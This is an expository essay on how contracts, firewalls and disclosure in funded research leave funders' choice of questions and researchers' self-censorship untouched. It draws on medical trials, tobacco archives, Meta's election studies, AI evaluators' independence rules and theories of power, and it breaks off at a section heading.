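# Why contracts, firewalls and disclosure leave funders' choice of questions and researchers' self-censorship untouched

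## What formal safeguards cover and what they leave open

Government agencies, companies and charitable foundations pay for most research, and they often have a stake in the results. A drug company, for example, would like its drug to work, and a ministry would like its policy to look sensible. Universities, journals and governments have created rules, called formal safeguards, to keep these interests from shaping the research. The main ones are contract clauses, firewalls and disclosure duties.

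Critics argue that these rules miss two kinds of influence: funders choose which questions get studied, and researchers are reluctant to displease people who may fund them later. This dispute has arisen in research on tobacco, medicines, food and alcohol, and now in AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

In *The Independence of Research*, Gläser, Ash and colleagues (2021) define independence as the extent to which people in science are free from influences that alter their choices. It is a matter of degree, and they see no reason to assume that more is always better once science has enough of it to function. They also distinguish the formal autonomy that rules grant from the actual autonomy a researcher has in a given situation, and the argument over formal safeguards is about how far the two differ.

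### Contracts, firewalls and disclosure

Contract clauses on publication, data and editorial control exist to stop a sponsor from burying results it dislikes. In 2001 a group of medical editors, including those of *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, described this abuse in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, an editorial for the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Investigators in company trials might have little say in the design and no access to the raw data, and the sponsor might bury unfavourable results. Many investigators accepted such terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else. The editors announced that they would refuse any study whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They wrote that contracts should give researchers a substantial say in trial design, access to the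 raw data, responsibility for the analysis and the right to publish. ICMJE (2026) has since added that agreements for sponsored research should expressly provide for authors' access to the data.

UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019), guidance from a partnership of universities and companies, describes the usual terms for company-funded university research in general. The company gets a limited time to read the manuscript, comment on it, have its own confidential information removed and, if necessary, file for a patent. It normally gets no veto over publication. Some universities allow one in rare circumstances, such as a threat to national security, and others never do.

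Lisa Bero writes in *When big companies fund academic research, the truth often comes last* that contracts often give the funder the final say on publication. Medical Xpress (2016) reported a study by Matthias Briel and colleagues of 647 trial protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Canada and Germany approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 70 percent mentioned an agreement on publication rights, and in 86 percent of those agreements the company kept some say over publication, up to a right to disapprove. The 86 percent figure combines weaker rights with vetoes, and the protocols are more than twenty years old, so it is a poor guide to how common vetoes are now. Still, it is a good reason to check the terms of a publication clause before assuming that the clause protects researchers.

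A firewall is a rule or body that separates funders from the people who design, run and report the research, to stop funders from picking a friendly team, steering the work or vetting the findings. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, studies air pollution and gets its core funding equally from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry. Its president, Daniel Greenbaum, described its firewall at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). The sponsors advise on priority topics, alongside scientists and environmental groups, but have no part in choosing the teams, overseeing the studies or reviewing the results. Nobody on the committee that selects research may work for the agency or the core industry funders, and a separate committee, which had no role in the study, reviews the final report.

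Disclosure means publishing who paid for the work and what ties the authors have, so that nobody can pass off sponsored work as disinterested. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to report their relationships and asks for an account of the sponsor's role in the study, but leaves the judgement to the reader. Nicholas Chartres, a science policy specialist who spoke at the National Academies workshop, called disclosure essential for identifying influence but said it does not protect the science from that influence.

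### One grant, from theme to renewal

In a hypothetical case with good rules throughout, a company that makes plastic food packaging offers $3 million for university research on recycling it. A chemist has two ideas that fit the theme: a faster way to sort mixed plastics, and a test of whether recycled plastic releases more contaminants into food than new plastic does. The chemist submits the sorting idea, and an independent panel approves it. The team designs the study, runs it and analyses the data, and finds odd residues in six samples. A draft of the article includes a paragraph about the residues, which is missing from the final version. The published article fully discloses who funded it. A year later the company considers a second round of funding, on which the salaries of two people on the team depend.

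| Step | Contract clause | Firewall | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company picks the theme | Nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| The chemist decides whether to apply, and with which idea | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The panel chooses among proposals | Nothing | Keeps the company out of the choice | Panel members declare their ties |
| The team designs the study | Gives the team a say in the design | Keeps the company out | Puts any role of the company on record |
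| The team runs and analyses it | Secures access to the data | Keeps the company out | Puts any role of the company on record |
| The team writes and publishes | Secures the right to publish | Provides independent review | Names the funder and the authors' ties |
| The team thinks about renewal | Nothing | Little | Nothing |

Apart from any advice the company takes on its theme, no safeguard applies until the chemist has written the proposal. HEI goes further than most here because outsiders help draw up its research plan every five years, but its sponsors still have a say in that plan and approve the institute's board. Once the study is done, a contract can secure the team's right to publish it but cannot entitle them to the next grant. The team would have less to fear if an independent panel decided renewals, although the company could still close the programme.

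The article could truthfully state that the company had no role in the design, analysis or writing. ICMJE wants sponsors' roles disclosed from study design onward. The US rule on financial conflicts of interest in research funded by the National Institutes of Health starts at a similar point. According to the National Academies, it aims to keep bias out of the "design, conduct, or reporting" of the work. People who map industry influence start earlier. Akl and Khamis (2019), in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, list nine steps of health research that companies can influence, starting with deciding which question has priority. Bero's "cycle of bias", which the National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?* (2023) summarises, has four points of entry and also begins with the agenda.

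A real programme closely resembled the invented one. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) reconstructed it from company papers and other records in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. Around the start of 2001, the cigarette maker Philip Morris was preparing to pay outside scientists for research on less harmful products. It invited applications from nine members of an expert committee that was then working on a report about such products. One of them, the pathologist Adi Gazdar, wanted to apply, but Kern Wildenthal, the president of Gazdar's university, refused to allow it. In a letter, Wildenthal conceded that the company meant to use peer review and to exert no control over publications. But the company kept final approval of each grant and required assurances that every study would "serve relevant business needs".

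Kevin Osborne, one of Philip Morris's own lawyers, had objected to a draft statement for the committee that described an "independent funding mechanism". He said the mechanism "isn't independent" and merely allowed the company to fund independent research. The researchers could be free in everything they did after the company had chosen what to pay for. A tobacco company is not a typical funder, so the case cannot show how common such terms are, but it shows that they can coexist with peer review and freedom to publish.

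### Agenda-setting and ordinary prioritising

Agenda-setting is deciding which questions researchers study and which they leave alone. Every funder does it, because no funder can pay for everything. The packaging company may have left contamination out of its theme for a legitimate reason, perhaps because a government laboratory already works on it. The complaint is about choices that a funder makes because of its stake in the answer. The test is whether the company would have ranked the questions in the same order if it sold glass instead of plastic. That is nearly impossible to check, because there is no otherwise identical glass company to compare it with.

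Bero conceded at the National Academies workshop that sponsors can fund whatever studies they want, but worried that the resulting body of evidence may be skewed. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a systematic review of what alcohol researchers think of industry money, cites Andreasson and McCambridge's view that a company may or may not pick a topic for scientific reasons, and that commercial reasons are likely to alter the research agenda. The review notes that these are opinions.

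A sponsor's influence over the choice of questions does not always favour the sponsor. At its sponsors' urging, HEI selected three teams to study low levels of fine particles in the air in the United States, Canada and Europe, and the teams found associations with harm to health. But half of HEI's core funding comes from a regulator, so this is weak evidence about what the car makers would have asked for alone.

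Why a funder leaves a question unstudied determines whether the funder deserves blame, but it matters less to what people know. If every funder has a respectable reason not to study contamination, nobody learns whether the packaging is safe.

### Self-censorship and ordinary editing

Anticipatory self-censorship is avoiding a topic, finding or criticism because of how a funder might react, even though nobody has asked the researcher to. This may be why the chemist shelved the contamination idea and the team cut its paragraph. But the sorting idea may have been better, and six samples may have been too few to be worth reporting. Competent researchers leave out a lot because it is weak or irrelevant.

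In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) similarly define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons "other than low scientific quality", and they include scholars who choose not to pursue or share their own controversial ideas. They focus more on moral and political controversy than on money, but they list funding agencies and donors among the possible censors. The difficulty they describe also applies where money is involved. Standards such as novelty, interest and even quality are vague enough that a reviewer can exaggerate a flaw in an unwelcome paper, often without noticing. An author deciding whether to include a paragraph about six samples has at least as much discretion, and may not know which consideration decided the matter.

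### Studies not done and sentences not written

A sponsor who vetoes an article leaves behind a manuscript, a contract and probably an angry researcher. Funders' choice of questions and researchers' self-censorship are harder to detect because they result in studies that are never done and sentences that are never written. Even published findings can be ambiguous. *Industry-funded research and publishing independence* (2015), a philosopher's essay, points out that a research group with only favourable findings may have bent its work to the funder or may just have happened to get those findings. In such cases, the essay suggests looking for other evidence, such as a legal document attesting that the researchers are independent. Such a document could help settle questions about the packaging study, but it would not reveal the proposal that the chemist kept in a drawer.

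Comparing many cases is more promising. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ceci and others sent ethics boards research proposals that differed only in whose treatment they would examine. The boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than proposals to test for it against women and minorities, and they gave reasons, such as small samples, that they did not apply evenly. No single rejection would have revealed this inconsistency. A similar experiment could in principle vary the funder and keep the finding the same.

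Surveys can only capture influences that people notice, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns that researchers may be unaware of outside influences on their agenda. Internal papers can reveal a funder's motives, but the tobacco archive became public because of American litigation, and few funders have faced similar lawsuits. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of alcohol researchers who took industry funding early in their careers, found little earlier research on the decision whether to seek such funding at all.

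Scarce evidence of funders' influence does not prove that it is absent, but critics also cannot treat every researcher's silence as self-censorship, because some researchers feel no pressure and have nothing critical to say.

### Three views

On one view, formal safeguards are enough. If the researchers control the design, the data and the publication, the study can be judged on its merits, and anyone who wants a different question answered can pay for it. *Guiding Principles for Funding Food Science and Nutrition Research*, from the food-research body IAFNS, takes a related approach. It offers funders "guardrails" that separate the funding from the science, together with more openness about their dealings with investigators. Tan and colleagues record that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds appealed to the same idea, citing a Society of Toxicology principle that research should be judged without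 regard to who paid for it. Reynolds had an interest in citing that principle, but this does not make the principle less sound.

A second view is that influence runs mainly through channels that safeguards miss. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes tobacco, drug, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies as driving research away from the questions most relevant to public health. Bero and Grundy argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that money may affect a study's results even when its methods meet high standards, for instance through the framing of the question. This view draws heavily on older theories in political science about how power keeps issues from being raised at all.

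A middle view is that funders' choice of questions and researchers' self-censorship do influence research, but less than critics say. The evidence on research agendas doesn't rule this out. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies found that industry ties bias academic agendas towards private needs, while others found no significant skew.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does a funder's choice of questions change what a whole field studies, or do other funders fill the gap? If a field answers the funded questions soundly and neglects the rest, do the people who rely on it end up with false beliefs, or only with fewer true ones? How often do researchers drop a topic or soften a criticism because of a funder, and how often would they have done so anyway? Do funders punish criticism, or do researchers fear a reaction that would never come?

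## The case that formal safeguards are enough

Somebody has to choose what research to fund, and everyone who chooses has interests. A ministry has policies to defend, a charity has a cause, and a panel of professors has favourite methods and sometimes rivals. People who think formal safeguards are enough see no reason why a company or a private donor should have less right to choose than these other funders. When the packaging company pays $3 million for research on sorting plastics, the public gets a result it would not otherwise have had. Research on contaminants loses no money, because it would be just as short of funds if the company had spent the $3 million on advertising.

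On this view, the funder owes the public only honest and open results. A measurement is not false just because somebody hoped for it, and anyone who thinks the funder asked the wrong question is free to ask another.

There is also a practical case for limiting rules to acts that an outsider can check, such as writing a veto into a contract. Outsiders cannot check a funder's motives for choosing a question in the same way, and a committee with the power to punish suspect motives could use it against any research it disliked. Self-censorship is even less suited to regulation. A researcher who keeps quiet despite a guaranteed right to publish has made a choice, possibly a cowardly one, and no contract clause can force them to write.

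The argument is serious, but it depends on the factual claims that the rules change what researchers report and that readers make sensible use of what authors disclose. The advice to ask another question also works only if somebody else can ask it, which may not be possible when the funder owns the data.

### Trial registration

Large heart trials provide evidence that a rule can change what researchers report. The rule is registration, which requires investigators to enter a trial in a public database before it has results and to name its primary outcome, the measurement on which they will judge the treatment. Registration applies whoever funds the trial, so it is not a safeguard against funders in particular. But it blocks one of the easier ways to please a sponsor, measuring many outcomes and then presenting whichever came out well as the point of the study.

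Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. They included only trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year, because researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so few failures would be missing from the record. That left 55 trials, 30 published before 2000 and 25 from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8 percent).

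Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant favourable result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, the investigators could have presented that result as the main finding, and the later group might have looked about as successful as the earlier one. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it does not depend on comparing two eras. However, it can't show how many of the earlier investigators picked a more favourable outcome in this way.

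The comparison between eras is weaker. Registration began for all of these trials at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some other explanations. Tougher comparisons do not explain the drop, for example, because the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60 percent before, 64 percent after). But ordinary heart care had improved, so a treatment had less to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish cause.

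Companies had co-sponsored 23 of the 25 later trials or contributed drugs to them, but only two of the 25 found a benefit. Evidently, trials with company support can produce disappointing results when investigators have to commit themselves beforehand. However, the main funder was a public institute. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that companies may run trials designed to show that a product works, while the institute funds trials whose answer is uncertain. Registration would not change that difference, which may partly explain why company-sponsored trials in general tend to favour the sponsor's product.

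### Independence rules for AI evaluators

Medicine has developed its rules over decades, while AI evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or AI companies' safety claims, are writing theirs now. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that published a common standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. AEF-1 bars the company whose system is under test from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It also requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

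Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, includes a promise that research contracts usually lack, to refuse money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of scientific inquiry off limits. Every year Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32 percent and OpenAI employees 6 percent, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings. The companies themselves provided nothing. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The policy allows paid evaluations, but Transluce had not yet carried any out.

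The promise about areas of inquiry shows that written rules can influence the choice of questions. A donor cannot make a gift conditional on Transluce avoiding a topic, and because the gifts are unrestricted, donors do not pick the projects either. But they do decide whether to give again. If donors who provide 38 percent of an organisation's income disliked a line of work, they could discourage it without a clause, and the staff would know that. Nothing in the policy suggests that this has happened, but such evidence would not normally appear in a policy.

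Other evaluators have different rules about funding. METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers might lose control of them, takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept significant free use of their models. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators should generally charge companies a fair market price for their work but take no grants or investments from them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. Apollo Research and SecureBio both refuse payment that depends on the result.

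METR also has a test for conflicts that no checklist covers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical essay, quotes it from METR's conflict policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a "reasonable person" outside METR who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test is demanding, but METR applies it to itself. It also applies only to the people who work on an assessment and does not cover whether METR chose the right risk to assess.

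Anthropic's dealings with METR show what a good contract can secure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. It redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, which it said was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that the verdict is METR's own, but they have to take much of it on trust because they cannot see most of the best evidence for it.

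Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 itself has many gaps. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company, so it misses people who left recently or have a job offer. One evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No". The essay cites METR's own list of disclosures for the talks, so readers could learn of them anyway. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a company from controlling the evaluator of a competitor's system. These are drafting faults that other fields have already fixed. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

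Another of the essay's objections is harder to meet by redrafting. An evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, even if the company pays them nothing. Evaluators evidently share this worry and don't consider editorial control enough. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for protection against retaliation by the companies and for funding arrangements that would leave evaluators confident of keeping their funding after unflattering findings.

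### What disclosure does

Disclosure depends first on authors reporting their funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two public records on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who have received its open awards or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, a database of publications, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta as a funder.

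The gap is suggestive, but one figure is a count of people and the other a count of publications. Some award holders may have published nothing from the award and others a great deal, so the comparison cannot yield a rate of non-disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found several papers whose authors named an industry funder and then declared no competing interests. They blame lax norms in the field and do not allege concealment.

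Better compliance creates a different problem, because a warning that applies to all studies doesn't help readers choose between them. Of the heart trial reports published from 2000 on, 28 percent had no disclosure section. In all the others, at least one author had a consulting relationship with industry.

Disclosure may also change the behavior of the person who discloses. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had been able to inspect it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested an average of about $20 if the guessers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did.

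The guessers who were warned discounted the advice too little and ended up worse off than those who were not. Advisers may have felt free to mislead a listener who had been warned, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The experiment is a weak guide to how authors behave in journals, because the participants had no professional reputation at stake and a scientific paper, unlike advice about a jar of coins, contains evidence that readers can examine. But it does show that disclosure can backfire when people have little other evidence.

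In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues came closer to testing how doctors read research in practice. They sent American internists summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, varying the trial's rigour and whether the summary listed a company, the National Institutes of Health or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell strong trials from weak ones, but they also marked down company-funded trials regardless of rigour. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the listed funder was a company as when it was the government.

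So doctors do notice disclosures and act on them. But they discounted the rigorous company trials along with the sloppy ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants readers to judge research on its merits. The doctors may have been right to do so if sponsors shape research in ways that a summary of the methods does not reveal. A disclosure line names the sponsor, but the reader has to guess how much the sponsor influenced the research.

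### Meta and the 2020 election

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election had unusually thorough safeguards. Meta ran it with outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. In some of the experiments, the team changed what consenting users saw, for example by showing them posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm, and then measured their political attitudes. The first four papers were published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The changes to people's feeds did not significantly affect how polarised they were.

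The terms set strict limits on Meta's payments and its control over the papers. Meta covered research costs, such as recruiting participants, but did not pay the academics or their universities for taking part. The academic lead authors had final control over what the papers said. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems, but it could not block a paper because it disliked the result. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and an outside rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project and reported on it.

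The terms did less to protect the academics' independence at the start of the project. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, both academic leads already had ties to Meta. The leads could choose their team only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with the company. Meta had to approve every experimental design. Its employees also handled the raw user data, which the academics could not see.

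Wagner concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for later collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission". The safeguards on money and publication seem to have worked, but the researchers still depended on Meta for what they could study and how.

Around the election, Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. In 2024, after the original paper was published, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that these measures had reduced the misinformation reaching the comparison group, the users who kept the ordinary algorithmic feed. The experiment had tested an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm, but readers could easily conclude that the algorithm normally shields people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues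 liken this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody is measuring the pollution. They object that reviewers and editors could not take the measures into account, because nobody had disclosed them in the papers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures "secret", which is too strong. Meta had said publicly in 2020 that it was taking emergency steps around the election, and it had good reason to take them with or without a study. The academic authors have stood by their findings. Their experiment is still a fair test of the feed as it was during those months, but a poor guide to Facebook in ordinary times. Preregistration was little help here. One of the studies openly listed three dozen departures from its plan, but a team can list only those it knows about and considers relevant.

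Bak-Coleman and colleagues also complain about the standard of proof. In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6 percent lower among people who had stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5 percent of the time, which passed the usual threshold for significance. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they were testing, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. In earlier studies, researchers inside Meta had used the ordinary threshold when they credited Facebook with raising turnout, and a laxer one, 0.1, when they credited it with improving well-being. The academics can hardly be faulted for using the more careful method, but across the whole body of research, harms had to meet a stricter standard than benefits.

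A later collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science has an even stronger publication rule. Reviewers approve each study plan in advance, and publication is guaranteed whatever the result. Four laboratories are to receive data on teenage users, but they may not request the specific content that the teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. Meta's own research suggests that this content matters. In that research, "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, against 3.3 percent for other teenagers. Without data on that content, the laboratories cannot find out whether such material does harm, even though they can publish anything they find.

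The advice to go and ask another question fails when a company holds the data. A foundation could pay for a study of what is in teenagers' feeds, but it could not supply Meta's records of them. Researchers can collect some data directly from users, but they risk a dispute with the company. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to a New York University group that was gathering data without the company's permission, and in 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. The advice works better for packaging, since anyone with a laboratory can buy recycled plastic and test it.

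### What better rules could repair

Many of these failures can be fixed. The AI Evaluator Forum could extend its checklist to recent jobs, job offers and competitors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals repeatedly ask authors, reviewers and editors to declare their interests, keep a shared database of those interests and retract papers whose authors fail to disclose. They would also require independent ethical approval for companies' experiments on people, and perhaps registration, which would give some idea of how many experiments companies run but never publish. A contract for the next election study could require the company to log every change it makes to the platform and give the log to the authors and editors before peer review. None of these measures requires universities to cut their ties with industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want them to, because some data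 are available only through those ties.

Access to data is a borderline case. A law can force a company to share data for a study it would rather not see, but a contract cannot, because the company can decline to sign it. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a basis for researchers to get platform data, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues present it as the example to follow. Such a law, though, takes part of the choice of questions away from the company, which is more than the defenders of contracts, firewalls and disclosure set out to do.

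In the remaining cases, as with the chemist, safeguards barely cover the time before a study is agreed or after it ends. Meta can decline to join a study of the next election, and a donor can stop giving to Transluce, without breaking any rule described here. Researchers who want to be asked back can foresee this. A funder could reassure them by committing money or access for several years with no right to cancel, though perhaps only until the final year.

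## How power keeps questions from being raised

A researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid offending a funder that has never complained. Does the funder have power over the researcher, even though it did nothing? American political scientists argued over a version of this question for decades, most fiercely in the 1960s and 1970s. They were studying city politics, but scholars of science later took up their ideas. In *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) urged their field to study inaction and missing funds, including the neglected research they called undone science, as well as decisions.

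### Who wins visible decisions

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To detect such power, he studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in the city of New Haven for *Who Governs?* (1961). For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. They were mostly different people in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

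Dahl's method was a response to writers who, in his view, had described ruling elites without testing the idea. G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, quotes a 1958 article in which Dahl found it "astounding" that neither C. Wright Mills nor Floyd Hunter had seriously examined specific cases. The great advantage of Dahl's method is that another investigator can check the result. If A and B openly want different things and A prevails, it is also fairly clear what B would otherwise have done. But the method works only where there is open disagreement, so it misses issues that nobody raises.

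### Issues that never come up

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that are harmless to them. They used the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the values, customs and procedures that regularly favour some groups' concerns over others'. A city's decisions could all look open while the same few people kept awkward subjects from coming up.

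David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, defends Dahl, who wrote about control of the agenda as early as 1953 and once calculated that there could be some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin argues that the dispute was mainly about how to detect power and hardly at all about Dahl's definition of it. This seems right, and it makes the debate useful for research funding. Most people would agree that a funder could influence a field silently but disagree about whether a particular funder has.

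In a second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz described a non-decision as a situation in which prevailing values, rules and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from a committee voting to do nothing, because the matter never reaches the committee.

Their example came from an earlier study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had ruled on their complaints or told them not to complain. They had worked out for themselves that the town's leaders could, and often did, act against people in their position.

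Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, had described this mechanism in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions, and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government*. A can influence B without doing anything, because B predicts what A would do and behaves accordingly. Friedrich's example was Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who evidently thought that the public had little influence, since he said it had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their next move. They avoided policies that would have caused trouble, so they seldom had to reverse one.

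Friedrich turned this into a rule of thumb for investigators. If they find that someone forced even one decision to be reversed, that person or group probably influences many other decisions too. By the same reasoning, a funder that once cancelled a grant after a critical article might influence every applicant who heard about it. The cancellation is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that any particular applicant kept quiet.

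Funders can also anticipate what researchers want. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have a perfect record but little power over Congress. Similarly, a funder whose calls always attract plenty of good applications may have chosen topics that researchers already liked. Bachrach and Baratz also allow for a "rule of misanticipated reactions", under which one party gives in to a wish that the other does not have or would never have enforced. Researchers who misjudge a funder may censor themselves as thoroughly as those who judge it correctly, although the funder is less to blame.

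Even the person who gives in may not know why. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power, which depends on the threat of a serious loss, from influence, which does not. They imagine an ambitious young man who unhappily obeys his rich uncle's every command. He may obey because he admires rich men or because he wants to inherit, and he may be unable to say honestly which. A chemist who gradually adopts a funder's priorities may be just as unsure why.

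### Power over what people want

Steven Lukes objected that Bachrach and Baratz still looked for a conflict, if only a hidden one, and presumed that everybody agreed if nobody had a grievance. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent grievances by shaping what people believe and want. People may accept their position because they cannot imagine an alternative to it, because it seems natural, or because they have learned to value it. Lukes also gave more weight to institutions, whose routines and inaction can keep an issue from arising without any one person having chosen that result.

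This theory covers much more than Dahl's, but it is easier to abuse, because anyone who disagrees with a contented group can say that power has made the group content. Lukes therefore required the investigator to have grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and to identify how somebody prevented them from doing so. The power-holder need not have intended or even noticed the effect, but must have been able to find out about it and act differently. In Lukes's example, cigarette companies did not exercise power over smokers' lives before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

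Lukes's 1974 essay defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests. In the enlarged edition of 2005, Lukes corrected this, accepting that power can also serve the interests of those subject to it, and that everyone has several interests, which may conflict. The first correction matters for research because all training shapes what people find interesting. Supervisors shape their students in this way every day, mostly to the students' benefit.

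### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Lukes's main evidence was Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Crenson found that differences in pollution levels and social make-up could not fully explain the neglect. The book compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962.

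Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its pollution law. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to keep the issue from arising in Gary for years. Once campaigners raised it, the company's executives agreed that pollution was terrible but committed to nothing. One campaigner thought an open fight would have achieved more. Gary finally acted largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel influenced the content of Gary's law without taking any action on it.

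Crenson then tested the explanation with interviews of political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power, where industry kept silent on the subject, and where local people were concerned with attracting business.

The comparison with East Chicago makes the case much stronger than Gary's silence alone would. Still, the two cities differed in their political parties as well as their employers, and comparing only two cities cannot separate those causes. The larger sample helps, but it shows only associations, and industry's reputation for power may partly reflect how many jobs it provides.

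Baldwin's main objection also concerns jobs. Lukes thought it obvious that the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned, assuming that clean air would not put them out of work. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". Steelworkers may have put up with the smoke because they wanted to keep their jobs. East Chicago needed steel jobs too, but it had several steel companies and could better survive the loss of one. If people in Gary kept quiet because they thought U.S. Steel would punish the city, Friedrich's rule applies. If they judged instead that pollution controls would make the mills less profitable and eliminate jobs, they made a hard choice that did not depend on the company's reputation. Crenson's comparison cannot fully distinguish these explanations.

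Later research has looked elsewhere for the causes of such differences. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (2025), Ann-Marie Szymanski asks why New Jersey built a stronger system of control after the Second World War than Ohio, which was also heavily industrial and had been a pioneer in the field, and examines the role of the institutions each state had inherited. A gap between two similar places is therefore a reason to look for hidden power, but not proof that power caused it.

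### The objection that nobody can study a non-event

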